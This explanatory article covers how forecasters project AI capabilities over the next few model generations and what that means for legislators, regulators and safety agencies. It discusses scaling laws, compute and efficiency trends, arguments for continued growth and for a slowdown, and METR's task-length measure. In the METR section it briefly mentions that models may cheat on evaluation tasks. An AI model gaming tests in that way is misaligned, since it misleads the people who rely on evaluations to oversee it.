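# Forecasting AI progress over the next few model generations, and why policymakers find it hard to plan for them

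## What is being forecast, and who needs the forecast

Forecasting AI progress means using what people can measure now to estimate what artificial intelligence systems will be able to do in the future. Much of the public discussion is about the arrival of artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly a system that does most economically valuable work at least as well as people do. But governments need forecasts over a short horizon of one to five years, because a law on AI takes time to draft, more time to come into force, and often some years more before anyone reviews it. By then it applies to models that did not exist when its drafters wrote it.

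The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a scientific review that grew out of the 2023 AI summit at Bletchley Park, calls the resulting problem an "evidence dilemma". A government that acts early may entrench measures that do not work, while one that waits for conclusive data may leave people exposed to harm. Forecasts can partly ease this dilemma. They draw on very different kinds of evidence, including experiments on how models improve with size, repeated tests, observation of real work, and the scored predictions of experts. The question is what legislators, regulators and safety agencies can learn from each kind about the near future.

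### Frontier models and model generations

A general-purpose AI model is a program that has learned from large amounts of data to do many kinds of task, such as writing text, producing images or writing computer code. A frontier model is one of the most capable of these at a given time. Models lose this status as more capable ones are released. GPT-4, from the US company OpenAI, was at the frontier in March 2023, and in October 2026 OpenAI removed it from the service through which developers use its models. Not every new model is a frontier model. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* presents Astra as the company's frontier model and Sol as an efficient one for everyday work.

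A model generation is a step from one of a developer's models to the next that is large enough to get a new major version number, such as the step from GPT-4 to GPT-5. OpenAI's models provide a convenient record of these steps.

| Model | Release | Months since the previous generation |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | 29 May 2020 | |
| GPT-4 | 14 March 2023 | 33 |
| GPT-5 | 7 August 2025 | 29 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 3 September 2026 | 13 |

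Smaller releases now come much faster than that. Between GPT-5.2, in December 2025, and GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, 5.4, 5.5 and 5.6, at intervals of four to eleven weeks. Its competitors keep a similar pace. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a study from the US research organisation RAND, reports that four leading developers released major models within 25 days in November and December 2025.

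Version numbers are a poor measure of AI progress because companies choose them. OpenAI's *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026) introduced a naming system in which the number identifies the generation, so by OpenAI's usage GPT-5.6 was already a new generation. The trade publication Techzine disagreed, saying that names are subjective and that GPT-5.6 was not as big a step as GPT-4 or o1. OpenAI's o1, released in September 2024, never had a GPT number, even though it made step-by-step reasoning a standard technique. A forecast about "the next generation" is therefore partly a forecast about branding, and a date or a measured ability is a more definite target.

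As of December 2026, leading models work as agents, carrying out many steps on a computer with little supervision, and they are strongest in mathematics, programming and computer security. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports a score of 98% on FrontierMath Tier 4, a set of mathematics problems that the research group Epoch AI built to stay beyond the reach of current models. In October AI solved hundreds of important mathematical problems, many of them open for decades, according to *Will we have AGI by 2030?*, an article by 80,000 Hours, an organisation that urges people to take up careers reducing the risks of AI. Astra is also the first model that OpenAI has rated "critical" for cybersecurity, according to Axios (2026) in *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts*. The rating means that a model can potentially find and exploit unknown weaknesses in well-protected systems without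 step-by-step human guidance. In most other fields models remain further from human level, though 80,000 Hours finds that they are improving there too. Lists of what AI cannot do go out of date quickly. Bengio and colleagues, using evidence up to December 2025, still included mathematical problems that need novel insight on theirs.

### Exponential growth and doubling time

A quantity grows exponentially when it multiplies by the same factor in every equal period. The doubling time is how long it takes to double. Suppose a quantity starts at 1 and doubles every six months. After one year it is 4, after two years 16, and after three years 64. Someone who saw it gain 3 in the first year and expected the same gain every year would predict 10 after three years, less than a sixth of the true figure.

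In symbols, a quantity that starts at N₀ and has a doubling time d reaches

N(t) = N₀ × 2^(t/d)

after a time t. People often quote growth as a yearly factor g instead, and the conversion is d = 12 × log 2 / log g, in months. Bengio and colleagues put the growth of training compute, the number of arithmetic operations that go into training a model, at about fivefold a year for the largest models. That is a doubling time of a little over five months.

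Charts of AI progress usually have a logarithmic vertical axis. On an ordinary axis, equal distances stand for equal differences. On a logarithmic axis they stand for equal ratios, so the distance from 1 to 10 is the same as the distance from 10 to 100. In the example above every doubling climbs the same distance and takes the same six months, and the points fall on a straight line. The algebra gives the same result, because taking logarithms of the formula yields

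log N(t) = log N₀ + (t/d) × log 2

which is a straight line in t with slope (log 2)/d. A straight line on such a chart therefore means constant percentage growth, here about 12% a month. A steeper line means a shorter doubling time, and a line that bends upward means that the doubling time is itself shrinking. A line that bends towards the horizontal means slower percentage growth, even if the quantity still gains more each year in absolute terms than it did the year before.

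A small difference in the doubling time makes a large difference to a forecast within a few years. The length of the coding, machine-learning and security tasks that models can complete doubled every seven months before 2024 and has doubled every four months since, according to 80,000 Hours. Over three years, the slower rate multiplies the starting length by about 35 and the faster rate by 512. The choice of start date also matters. Bengio and colleagues say in one place that training compute could grow 125-fold by 2030, and in another that it could grow roughly 3,000-fold. Fivefold annual growth multiplies compute by 125 over three years and by 3,125 over five, so a two-year difference in start date accounts for the gap.

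None of this arithmetic explains why growth would continue. Bengio and colleagues note that the speed of passenger aircraft climbed quickly from 1930 to 1960, then levelled off at about 500 knots because of practical limits, while the computing power of chips kept doubling about every two years for five decades. An engineer in 1960 could not have known from a chart of past aircraft speeds alone which of these patterns would follow.

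### Four things a forecast may be about

People who seem to disagree about the future of AI are often forecasting different things. Sarma and colleagues separate three stages: a capability exists somewhere, probably inside the company that developed it; people use it widely; and it measurably changes the economy or national security. They mention inputs, such as computing power, as a possible fourth object, attractive to lawmakers because inputs are comparatively easy to observe, but crude as a guide to capability. At a short horizon it helps to be stricter about the first stage, since what researchers usually observe is a score on a test, and a score is only a sign of a capability. That leaves four objects of forecasting:

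- inputs, chiefly computing power and money;
- scores on tests, known as benchmarks;
- work that AI does in practice;
- effects on society, such as changes in employment or security.

A forecast of one of these things does not reliably predict the next, because each link between them has already failed in some case. For example, Bengio and colleagues note that OpenAI probably trained GPT-5 with less compute than its predecessor, GPT-4.5, yet GPT-5 did better on a range of tests because better algorithms got more out of each operation. Ranking the two models by training compute alone would have put them in the wrong order.

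Models tend to do better in controlled tests than in real jobs, a difference that Bengio and colleagues call the "evaluation gap". A model that scores 90% on a programming benchmark may still be unable to build a working application. In one study they cite, an AI agent's code passed a test of whether it ran, but people still had to put considerable work into its documentation, formatting and quality before a real project could use it.

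The last link, from use to social effects, is the slowest and least regular. Sarma and colleagues report that productivity gains across US manufacturing lagged two to four decades behind factories' first adoption of electricity. Bengio and colleagues estimate that medical AI that matches doctors' accuracy in research settings often needs another three to five years for approval, integration into clinics and staff training. Yet software can spread immediately over existing networks, and OpenAI's chatbot ChatGPT had 100 million users within two months of its launch. History is therefore much better evidence that there will be a lag than of how long it will last.

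Forecasts of AI progress depend heavily on which outcome is being forecast. In a 2023 survey discussed by Sarma and colleagues, AI researchers gave a median date of 2047 for when machines would outperform people at every task, and 2116 for when labour would be fully automated. Full automation also requires employers to adopt the machines, which accounts for some of the 69-year gap. The wording of the questions accounts for some of it too, but nobody can say how much.

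Sarma and colleagues also rate the signals forecasters rely on. They judge trends in compute and investment highly robust and the continuation of scaling laws (fitted formulas that link a model's error to its compute, size or data) moderately robust, and they give forecasts of economic impact a low rating. The ratings reflect how consistent and independent each signal is, not how accurately it predicts a date. They are also judgements about existing literature, and language models drafted most of the study's text, which the researchers then checked. Still, the order is awkward for governments because the things that are easiest to forecast are the furthest from what the public cares about.

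### What different policymakers need

Legislators write definitions and duties that must stand for years, so they need to look across the whole short horizon and sometimes past it. A single predicted date is of little use to them. They need a range of plausible outcomes so they can check whether a definition would still pick out the intended models at either end. The range is wide. Bengio and colleagues, drawing on work by the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development, set out four plausible scenarios for 2030, in which progress stalls, slows, continues or accelerates. If progress stalls, AI still needs substantial human help with work that would take a person hours, while if it accelerates, AI matches or surpasses people at cognitive tasks.

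Legislators also have the most use for forecasts of social effects, because their remedies are slow to build. Sarma and colleagues argue that a government can wait for observed job losses or falling wages before it activates support for workers. But setting up that support, such as retraining programmes and better unemployment insurance, takes years of legislative and administrative work, so a parliament that starts only when displacement appears in the statistics will have no support ready to activate.

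A regulator applies existing law, and a forecast of one to three years is enough for most of its decisions. It has to estimate how many models will fall within its remit and how many specialists it must hire. If the law defines its scope by training compute, the regulator also needs to know how quickly better algorithms will let developers reach the same capability with less. Bengio and colleagues calculate that, at the upper end of current estimates, the same capabilities could need 10 to 100 times less compute by 2030, in which case dangerous models could fall below a threshold that would previously have covered them. Guidance that names a particular test can also become outdated. Sarma and colleagues observe that leading benchmarks often saturate within two years of release, meaning that models score so high that the test no longer tells them apart.

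A safety agency, such as the UK's AI Security Institute, tests models for dangerous abilities and needs forecasts that look from weeks to about a year ahead. Sarma and colleagues point out that a model able to help design dangerous pathogens is a concern from the moment it exists, whether or not anyone sells it. The agency therefore has to predict what the next one or two releases will be able to do and prepare tests that today's models cannot pass. It may have little warning. OpenAI stated on 26 June 2026 that GPT-5.6 Sol did not cross the company's critical threshold for cybersecurity, but ten weeks later it released GPT-6 Astra, which crossed that threshold.

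Errors also have different consequences for these bodies. An agency that builds testing capacity too soon has spent some money on staff and equipment it will probably need anyway, but one that builds it too late may miss a dangerous model. For this reason, Sarma and colleagues advise that security policy should assume the shorter of the plausible timelines. They are more cautious about regulation in general. A premature or badly designed rule can favour large companies that can afford to comply, hinder defensive uses of AI, and discourage research projects, which nobody can count because they never began.

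## Scaling experiments and records of inputs: what more computing power predicts

Forecasters can estimate how well a future model will perform from the computing power used to train it. Researchers first train many models of different sizes, measure how well each performs, and fit a formula that relates computing power to performance. They then use records of past spending and hardware to project how much computing power developers will have for training in a given year. Putting that projection into the formula gives a predicted level of performance for that year.

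Both steps can go wrong. The formula works well for a model's error at predicting text, but much less reliably for the tasks people want done. The projection extends a trend that has held since 2020, and researchers disagree about whether it can last until 2030.

### The scaling law

A language model learns by predicting text. Developers split the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and train the model to predict each token from the ones before it. The loss measures how far its predictions are from the real text, so a lower loss is better. A scaling law fitted to the losses of many models usually takes the form of a power law:

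L(C) = E + A / C^α

L is the loss and C is the training compute in floating-point operations (FLOP). E is the irreducible loss, which would remain even with unlimited compute because no model can predict text perfectly. The constant A sets the size of the reducible part of the loss, and the exponent α sets how quickly that part shrinks as compute grows. *Neural Neural Scaling Laws* (Hu, Pan and colleagues, 2026) gives a shorter version without E, in which L is only the reducible loss.

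Under the law that OpenAI researchers published in 2020, ten times the compute lowers the loss by about 11%, according to Asterisk's *Moore’s law may be coming to an end*. If E is ignored, the exponent α is small, about 0.05, since 10^−0.05 is 0.89. A model with a loss of 3.00 would improve to 2.67 with ten times the compute, 2.38 with a hundred times and 2.12 with a thousand times. Each step takes ten times as much compute as the one before and lowers the loss by slightly less. Halving the loss would take about a million times the compute. If training compute keeps growing fivefold a year, it will grow tenfold every 17 months and a millionfold in eight or nine years.

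A model can become much more capable even when its loss falls only slightly. The loss is an average over every token, easy or hard, and Hu and colleagues argue that this averaging hides information about what a model has learned.

The 2020 law came from Jared Kaplan and colleagues, who also advised developers how to use more computing power. Training compute is roughly six times the number of parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) multiplied by the number of training tokens, so a developer can use more compute on a bigger model, more text or both. Kaplan's team favoured bigger models. In 2022 Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind found that parameters and data should grow in equal proportion, an approach now called Chinchilla scaling. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) summarises later work on what went wrong in 2020. Kaplan's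 team had used small models, left some parameters out of the count, and given models of every size the same warm-up period in training. The two approaches are about equally efficient within the range that the team tested and diverge only at the larger scales where developers wanted to use the law.

The general pattern has lasted longer than the 2020 recipe. Bengio and colleagues report that the relationship between compute and performance has held across a millionfold range of model sizes. They describe scaling laws as empirical regularities that may break down beyond the range of past experience. A lower loss also does not guarantee a useful product. OpenAI discontinued GPT-4.5 even though its technical gains were in line with scaling laws.

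### From prediction error to test scores

A safety agency needs to know whether the next model will be able to write working malware, and a forecast of loss is of little use for that. The agency needs a forecast of downstream performance, meaning how well a trained model does on actual tasks. In 2023 OpenAI showed that downstream performance could be forecast when it predicted GPT-4's success rate on a set of programming problems from models trained with a thousandth of the compute (Krajewski, Shidani and colleagues, 2025, *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training*). The average success rate followed the trend, though results on some individual problems deviated from it.

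Researchers disagree about how often this works. In *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025) reexamined 46 tasks from an earlier scaling study and grouped them by how performance changed with scale. Only 18 (39%) showed improvement smooth enough for a simple formula to predict. On the others, performance fell with scale, rose and then fell, fluctuated, showed no trend, or stayed flat and then rose sharply.

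Lourie and colleagues also found that apparently minor choices could reverse a result. To compare models trained on different collections of text, researchers measure each model's loss on a common sample. Which of two training collections looked better on a question-answering test called CoQA depended on whether that sample was web text or computer code. These findings rest on data from only two projects, and Lourie and colleagues accept that better methods may eventually make downstream laws reliable.

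Schaeffer, Levi and colleagues (2025), in *Pretraining Scaling Laws for Generative Evaluations of Language Models*, asked how far ahead such a forecast can reach. They used Pythia, a family of eight open models with saved copies from different points in training, which together cover about five orders of magnitude of compute. They gave the models school mathematics problems and fitted this law to the results:

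−log(pass rate) = E + A / C^α

They then ran a backtest, which means forecasting a result that is already known. They fitted the law only to the models trained with less compute, predicted the score of the one trained with the most, and compared the prediction with its actual score. The forecast was reliable if some of the fitted models were within about two orders of magnitude of the target's compute. The error on the left-hand side of the formula then levelled off at about 10%. When all the fitted models were smaller than that, the error grew and the fitted constants became unstable.

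At fivefold annual growth, computing power increases by two orders of magnitude in just under three years. That would cover much of the short horizon, but the result comes from a single family of models trained with the same recipe, at a much smaller scale than today's frontier. The largest Pythia model took about 2 × 10²² FLOP to train. Epoch AI estimates that Grok 4, from Elon Musk's xAI, took about 5 × 10²⁶, more than 20,000 times as much.

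Krajewski and colleagues, who worked at Apple, are more optimistic. They carried out 130 training experiments with models of up to 17 billion parameters and tested them on 12 benchmarks. They found that accuracy, written Q and adjusted for the score that random guessing would achieve, follows a simple law:

−log Q = A / C^α

This formula produces an S-shaped curve. If every tenfold increase in compute halves −log Q, which is the same as taking the square root of Q, a model that starts at 0.4% accuracy would rise to 6%, 25%, 50%, 71% and 84% over five tenfold increases. Krajewski and colleagues fitted the law to their smaller runs and predicted the accuracy of runs with up to 6.7 times more compute. Their predictions were off by two percentage points on average and by 5.6 on the worst benchmark. They predicted accuracy directly from compute because a forecast that goes from compute to loss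 and then from loss to accuracy compounds the errors of both stages.

The two camps disagree less than the titles of their papers suggest. Krajewski and colleagues extrapolated a short way, about 14 months of growth at current rates, and kept the mixture of training data fixed. They also excluded from the fit any run that scored less than five percentage points above guessing. This is a reasonable way to reduce noise, but it removes the flat start of the curve, where a dangerous ability would be if no model had it yet.

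Forecasts also become less accurate when the training recipe changes. Hu and colleagues, whose team includes Lourie and Cho, tested formulas that link loss to accuracy by a logistic (S-shaped) curve. The error was about four times as large for models with different training data, sizes and designs as for familiar ones. The team also trained a small neural network on records of past training runs. Given data from the first fifth of a new run, it predicted accuracy over the rest with an average error of 1.99 percentage points across 66 tasks, compared with 3.56 for the logistic formulas. But a forecast of how one training run will end is mainly useful to the developer paying for that run.

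Public bodies may find it more useful to know the best score that developers can realistically get from a given amount of compute. Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2026) estimated this in *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities*, using results on six benchmarks for about 7,000 versions of open-weight models, which anyone can download and modify. For each amount of pretraining compute, they estimated the score that 98% of models do not exceed. At 10²⁴ FLOP, that score was 83% on a test of following instructions and 54% on difficult competition mathematics.

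Zhang and colleagues then fitted the ceilings to models from one period and checked them against models released in the next. On four of the six benchmarks the ceiling barely moved, and the share of newer models above it stayed within two percentage points of the intended 2%. In mathematics the ceiling kept rising, so later models achieved more with the same compute. Post-training, the further training that turns a raw text predictor into a usable product, probably explains much of the difference. Raw models were close to the ceiling on tests of knowledge but far below it on mathematics. A law that uses a fixed amount of compute as a stand-in for ability would therefore become outdated faster for some abilities than for others. The check covered only periods of a few months and amounts of compute that both sets of models had used, so it is weak evidence about models larger than any yet built.

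### Abrupt abilities and the choice of metric

Some abilities seem to appear suddenly as models grow. In 2022 Jason Wei and colleagues described tasks at which models below a certain size do no better than chance while larger ones succeed. Such abilities became known as emergent. Bengio and colleagues give the example of adding large numbers, where models improved sharply once users prompted them to work step by step. If dangerous abilities arise in this way, tests on smaller models may give no warning of them.

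Rylan Schaeffer and colleagues replied in 2023 that some of these jumps result from how researchers score models. On a task that requires 20 correct steps, a model that is 90% reliable at each step succeeds 12% of the time, while one that is 99% reliable succeeds 82% of the time. Researchers who record only completed tasks see a sudden leap, even though reliability at each step rose by only nine percentage points, an improvement they might have predicted from earlier models if they had recorded individual steps.

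This explains some cases of emergence but not all. Lourie and colleagues cite later research in which certain abilities stayed "stubbornly emergent" under other metrics, and Krajewski and colleagues cite evidence that some abilities appear only after the loss falls below a particular value. The all-or-nothing score is also often the one that matters to a government, since a cyberattack may fail if just one of its 20 steps goes wrong. The practical question is whether testers can identify, in advance, a finer measure that starts to change before the ability appears.

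Repeated attempts provide one such measure. A model that solves a problem once in a thousand tries will look incapable if tested once, but it will almost certainly succeed at least once in 10,000 tries. Schaeffer and colleagues counted a problem as solved if any of k attempts succeeded. A safety agency could use the same method to detect an ability while it is still rare, though it would need to do far more testing. It might not be able to forecast further ahead. With 10,000 attempts per problem, the backtests needed models within 1.5 orders of magnitude of the target, compared with two orders for a single attempt.

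### What pretraining laws leave out

The laws described so far relate performance to pretraining, the first and traditionally largest stage of training. Since 2024, much of the progress in AI has come from reinforcement learning and from letting models reason longer before they answer.

In this kind of reinforcement learning, developers give a model a problem whose answer they can check, such as a mathematical puzzle. The model writes out a chain of reasoning, and if it reaches the right answer, the developers adjust the model to make similar reasoning more likely. The effect can be large. In 2023, GPT-4 did only slightly better than random guessing on GPQA Diamond, a test of PhD-level science questions. OpenAI then produced o1 by applying reinforcement learning to GPT-4o, and o1 scored 70%, according to 80,000 Hours. A law based on pretraining compute could not have predicted that gain,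 because the pretraining had not changed.

Developers were able to scale up reinforcement learning very quickly at first because they were spending so little on it. The Chinese company DeepSeek spent only about $1 million on computing power for this stage of training its R1 model. 80,000 Hours reports that by October 2026 reinforcement learning made up most training compute, so it can now grow only about as fast as the total. A forecaster who extends the gains of 2024 to 2026 in a straight line may therefore be extending a one-off surge. It is also unclear how far the method will carry over to work such as business strategy, where checking an answer is slow and expensive.

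A model that reasons for longer uses more compute each time it runs. OpenAI found that o1's accuracy on coding problems kept rising as it reasoned for up to 100 times longer than normal. A model's ability therefore depends partly on how much compute the user gives it. 80,000 Hours estimates that a user who paid 100,000 times the usual price could get an answer that would otherwise become available about two years later. The AI system that solved one of the Millennium Prize problems, a famous set of open questions in mathematics, generated more than 100 billion tokens in the process, which 80,000 Hours equates to over a thousand years of human thought. A regulator that tests models on an ordinary budget could underestimate what a wealthy user can do with them.

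Researchers have begun to add run-time compute to their formulas. Krajewski and colleagues extended their law to include the number of attempts at a programming problem, and the extended law predicted held-out results with an average relative error of about 8%. It covers only repeated short attempts, which are simpler than one long chain of reasoning. Forecasters also lack data. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* explains that companies disclose too little about post-training compute for outsiders to work out a growth trend.

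### How fast the inputs are growing

To project compute, the second step of the forecast, researchers rely heavily on records kept by Epoch AI, whose database covers more than 3,700 models. The table gives growth rates from Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026) and, for data centres, from its *AI scaling* page.

| Input | Growth per year | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| Training compute of frontier language models | 5× | 5.2 months |
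| Cost of training a frontier model | 3.5× | 6.6 months |
| Computing capacity of the largest data centre | 3.3× | 7 months |
| Computing power of all AI chips sold per quarter | 2.5× | 9 months |
| Chip performance per dollar | 1.49× | 21 months |

The figures are roughly consistent. If developers spend 3.5 times as much on training each year and each dollar buys 1.49 times as much performance, training compute should grow 5.2-fold a year, which is within Epoch AI's 90% confidence interval of fourfold to sixfold. The most recent part of the trend is the least certain because little public data has been available since early 2025 on the training compute of closed models, which developers keep on their own servers.

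The largest training runs have been growing much faster than the world's supply of AI chips. Developers have done this by using a bigger share of the chips for longer periods, which they cannot keep doing indefinitely. Supply growth has also slowed, from about sixfold in 2023 to 2.5-fold a year since 2024. Epoch AI sees some signs of a further slowdown, but they are not statistically significant and may only reflect a lull between generations of chips.

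Spending by the leading companies is still rising steeply. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023. Epoch AI estimates that Anthropic's compute spending is growing fourfold a year and OpenAI's threefold. Only part of this spending goes into training, because the same chips also serve customers, whose demand appears to be growing much faster than supply.

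### Algorithmic efficiency

Better algorithms and data get more out of each operation, so forecasters multiply training compute by the gain in efficiency to calculate effective compute. If training compute grows fivefold in a year and efficiency improves threefold, effective compute grows fifteenfold.

Nobody knows the rate of algorithmic improvement precisely. Published estimates collected by Epoch AI range from 1.1-fold to 300-fold a year. One common method is to choose a level of performance and track how the least compute needed to reach it changes over time. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* uses this method. The method measures how quickly developers catch up with a level that someone has already reached, and they have shortcuts that the first developers lacked, such as training on the outputs of a stronger model.

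Other methods give lower figures. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) combines benchmark scores with training compute and release dates. Its central estimate is an improvement of about sixfold a year, with a range from no improvement to 50-fold. *The Price of Progress* (2025) uses the cost of running models, and finds that the price of a given benchmark score has fallen five- to tenfold a year, or about threefold after removing the effects of competition and cheaper hardware. Gundlach, in *Measuring the Dark Energy of AI Progress*, finds an improvement of only 1.6-fold when the training data and model size stay the same.

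This uncertainty about efficiency is much larger than the uncertainty about compute. If training compute grows fourfold to sixfold a year, it will increase by a factor of 64 to 216 over three years. The best guess in Epoch AI's newsletter on efficiency is a tenfold improvement a year, with an 80% chance that the true figure is between twofold and 50-fold. Over three years, that range compounds to an improvement of between 8-fold and 125,000-fold.

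There may not be a single rate of algorithmic progress. Earlier research had credited better algorithms with a 22,000-fold gain in efficiency between 2012 and 2023. Gundlach and colleagues tried to trace this gain by removing well-known improvements from a small model and measuring how much more compute it then needed. Together, the improvements reduced the compute needed by less than a factor of ten. Most of the gain that the team could reconstruct, 88% on a logarithmic scale, came from two changes that help more as compute increases. One was the switch from the LSTM, an older type of network, to the transformer, the design behind today's language models. The other was Hoffmann's correction of Kaplan's recipe.

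If Gundlach and colleagues are right, efficiency has improved largely because developers kept building bigger models, and it will improve more slowly if growth in compute slows. A forecast that treats the two as independent would then be too confident that gains in one can make up for a slowdown in the other. But the evidence for this is thin. The experiments used no more than about 10¹⁸ FLOP, so the team had to extrapolate across roughly five orders of magnitude to the scale of real models. Epoch AI's newsletter suggests that better training data also explains much of the gain. AI systems that carry out algorithmic research could also change the rate of improvement, which historical averages would not capture.

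### The case for growth until about 2030

Most of the argument for continued growth comes from studies of whether each possible shortage, on its own, would stop the trend. Frontier training compute would have to reach about 10,000 times the GPT-4 level by 2030 to continue the trend.

Electricity supply looks sufficient for the largest training runs in 2030. Bengio and colleagues report that these runs will need 4 to 16 gigawatts, enough for millions of US homes, and that US construction plans can probably support runs of about 10 gigawatts. They also think chip production could support a model with 100,000 times the compute of GPT-4, ten times what the trend requires. But Epoch AI's *Can AI scaling continue through 2030?* gives a range of 5,000 to 300,000 times, the low end of which falls short of the trend.

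Data is harder to assess because so much depends on its quality. Epoch AI estimates that the indexed web holds about 500 trillion words and will grow by half by 2030, and that images, video and audio could triple the usable total. Bengio and colleagues put high-quality public text at only about 10 trillion tokens, which training sets are already approaching. Reinforcement learning eases the shortage in mathematics and programming, where a model can generate its own solutions and developers can keep the correct ones for training. In fields where answers are hard to check, training on a model's own output can compound errors from one generation to the next.

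Bengio and colleagues estimate that the computing for a current frontier training run costs about $500 million, and they expect the next generation to cost between $1 billion and $10 billion. Frontier AI companies together already earn around $100 billion a year, according to 80,000 Hours, so they can afford runs of that size.

Epoch AI's *Epoch impact report 2025* describes a study that found developers could probably overcome each bottleneck it examined. Google DeepMind, which has an interest in the answer, commissioned the study. The physical evidence for the next two years is stronger. A gigawatt-scale data centre takes about two years to build, so much of the capacity for 2028 is already under construction. The largest known site, xAI's Colossus 2 in Memphis, has the computing power of 1.5 million Nvidia H100 chips, the usual unit of comparison. Epoch AI expects Meta's Hyperion site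 to reach the equivalent of 3.7 million H100s by January 2028.

### The case that growth is slowing

The case for a slowdown begins with the leading companies' computing power growing faster than the world's chip supply. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that OpenAI and Anthropic together used 15% to 20% of the world's working AI compute at the end of 2025. If they start at 20% and quadruple their compute each year while the world total triples, they will have about 40% after two and a half years and about 80% after five. From then on, their compute could grow only as fast as the total supply. To sustain fourfold growth, the industry would have to more than double its capital spending every year, starting from about $1 trillion, which Epoch AI thinks would be feasible only if AI had begun to speed up economic growth dramatically.

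Chip factories may also limit how fast computing power grows. 80,000 Hours reports that AI chips already use around half of the most advanced production capacity at TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes nearly all of them. Once they use all of it, output can grow only as fast as TSMC builds new factories, which depend on lithography machines from a single Dutch supplier, ASML. Even at full capacity, ASML might be able to support only 20% annual growth in chip production from 2029. With chips also improving by 30% a year, available compute would grow by about 50% a year.

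Larger projects also take longer to complete. A company can rent $30 million worth of chips almost immediately, but a $3 billion data centre takes one or two years to build, and a $300 billion investment would require new chip factories, which take four or five years. Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* estimates that every tenfold increase in compute adds about a year between planning a model and deploying it. Investors who want to see a return before committing more money therefore have to wait longer each time. On this reasoning, a trillion-dollar computing cluster that a trendline projects for 2030 would arrive in about 2035. The delay can vary, however, as xAI built its first Colossus data centre in 122 days.

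The length of training runs is approaching a limit too. Epoch AI finds that runs have lengthened by a factor of 1.4 a year since 2020, and that runs of more than about nine months make little economic sense, because later runs with newer chips and methods overtake them. On current trends, frontier developers will reach that limit around 2027. Longer runs have contributed about a third of the growth in training compute since 2018, so once runs stop lengthening, developers would need to add chips even faster to keep compute growing at the same rate.

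Money may be the tightest constraint. By June 2026, capital spending by Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle was on course to exceed the cash from their operations within months, according to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*. They would then have to borrow, raise money from investors or draw on savings. *Slowdown After 2028*, an essay on an online forum, argues that funding cannot sustain the current pace beyond about 2029 unless AI becomes a transformative commercial success. Without that success, the essay argues, repeating this decade's increase in pretraining compute would take until about 2050.

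Earlier warnings of this kind came too soon. Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) predicted a slowdown in compute growth not long after AlphaFold, DeepMind's breakthrough protein-folding system. In a later summary, CSET reported initial signs of the slowdown and calculated that raising a training budget from $10 million to $100 million increased the success rate of AI-written programs from about 65% to 75%, and that a trillion-dollar model would reach only 90%. Users had already beaten those figures by finding better ways to apply existing models. Epoch AI's records still show training compute growing fivefold each year.

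The two cases overlap. Studies that expect growth until 2030 mostly show that it is physically possible, and leave open whether investors will pay for it. Forecasters who expect a slowdown generally place it after 2027 or 2028, and few of them expect progress to stop. Epoch AI points out that even if spending stayed flat, companies could keep adding chips for years and training new models on the compute they had. A rule drafted now and first reviewed in 2028 will probably apply to models built during rapid growth in compute. The range of possible outcomes is much wider by 2031. If compute were growing by 50% a year, a tenfold increase would take nearly six years instead of 17 months, and 80,000 Hours estimates that advances which used to take two years would take three to five.

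## Repeated measurements of what models can do

Forecasters can also measure what each new model can do and extend the trend, without knowing how much computing power a company used or how good its algorithms were. But they need a test that stays informative for years as models improve, and few tests do.

Scores on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam on subjects from history to genetics, rose until the benchmark saturated, as is typical. GPT-3 scored 43.9% in 2020, GPT-4 scored 86.4% in 2023 and GPT-4.1 scored 90.2% in 2025, according to Timothy Lee (2026), in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*. About 6.5% of the questions contain errors, so a model cannot get much above 93% without cheating. Since 2024 every frontier model has scored between 88% and 93%, and the differences could be noise. MMLU's lead author helped write a harder successor, Humanity's Last Exam, but forecasters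 cannot combine the two sets of scores into one trend because they cannot tell from the scores alone how much harder the new exam is.

Two research groups have built scales that last longer. METR, a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, measures the length of the tasks that models can complete. Epoch AI combines dozens of benchmarks into a single index. METR's chart has become better known. The AI Futures Project, the group behind the scenario *AI 2027*, called it "the best benchmark currently available for extrapolating to very capable AIs", according to Transformer's *Against the METR graph*.

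### How METR measures a time horizon

METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) observed that AI agents often seemed to have the skills for each step of a job but struggled to string many steps together. Task length therefore looked like a natural measure of difficulty. In the technical paper of the same name, Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) define a model's 50% time horizon as the time humans typically take to complete the tasks that the model completes with a 50% success rate.

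METR first times people on the tasks it gives to AI agents. According to its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, it hires professionals in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, with about five years of relevant experience on average. They generally get the same instructions and tools as the agents and work as fast as they can. METR defines a task's length as the geometric mean of the successful times, which gives one very slow person less weight than an ordinary average would. Where it has no reliable timings, it uses an expert's estimate or the time someone took while checking the task for faults.

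METR then connects the model to software that lets it use a computer, tests the set-up on a small set of practice tasks, and runs the model six times on each task in the main suite. Automatic graders score the results, and human reviewers examine any run in which the model may have cheated.

The next step is to fit a curve that relates success to task length:

p = σ(β(log h − log t))

Here p is the probability that the model completes a task that takes a human expert time t. The function σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^−x) turns any number into a probability. The fitted parameters for each model are h, its time horizon, and β, which sets how steeply p falls as tasks get longer. When a task is as long as the horizon, log h − log t is zero, so p is σ(0), or 50%.

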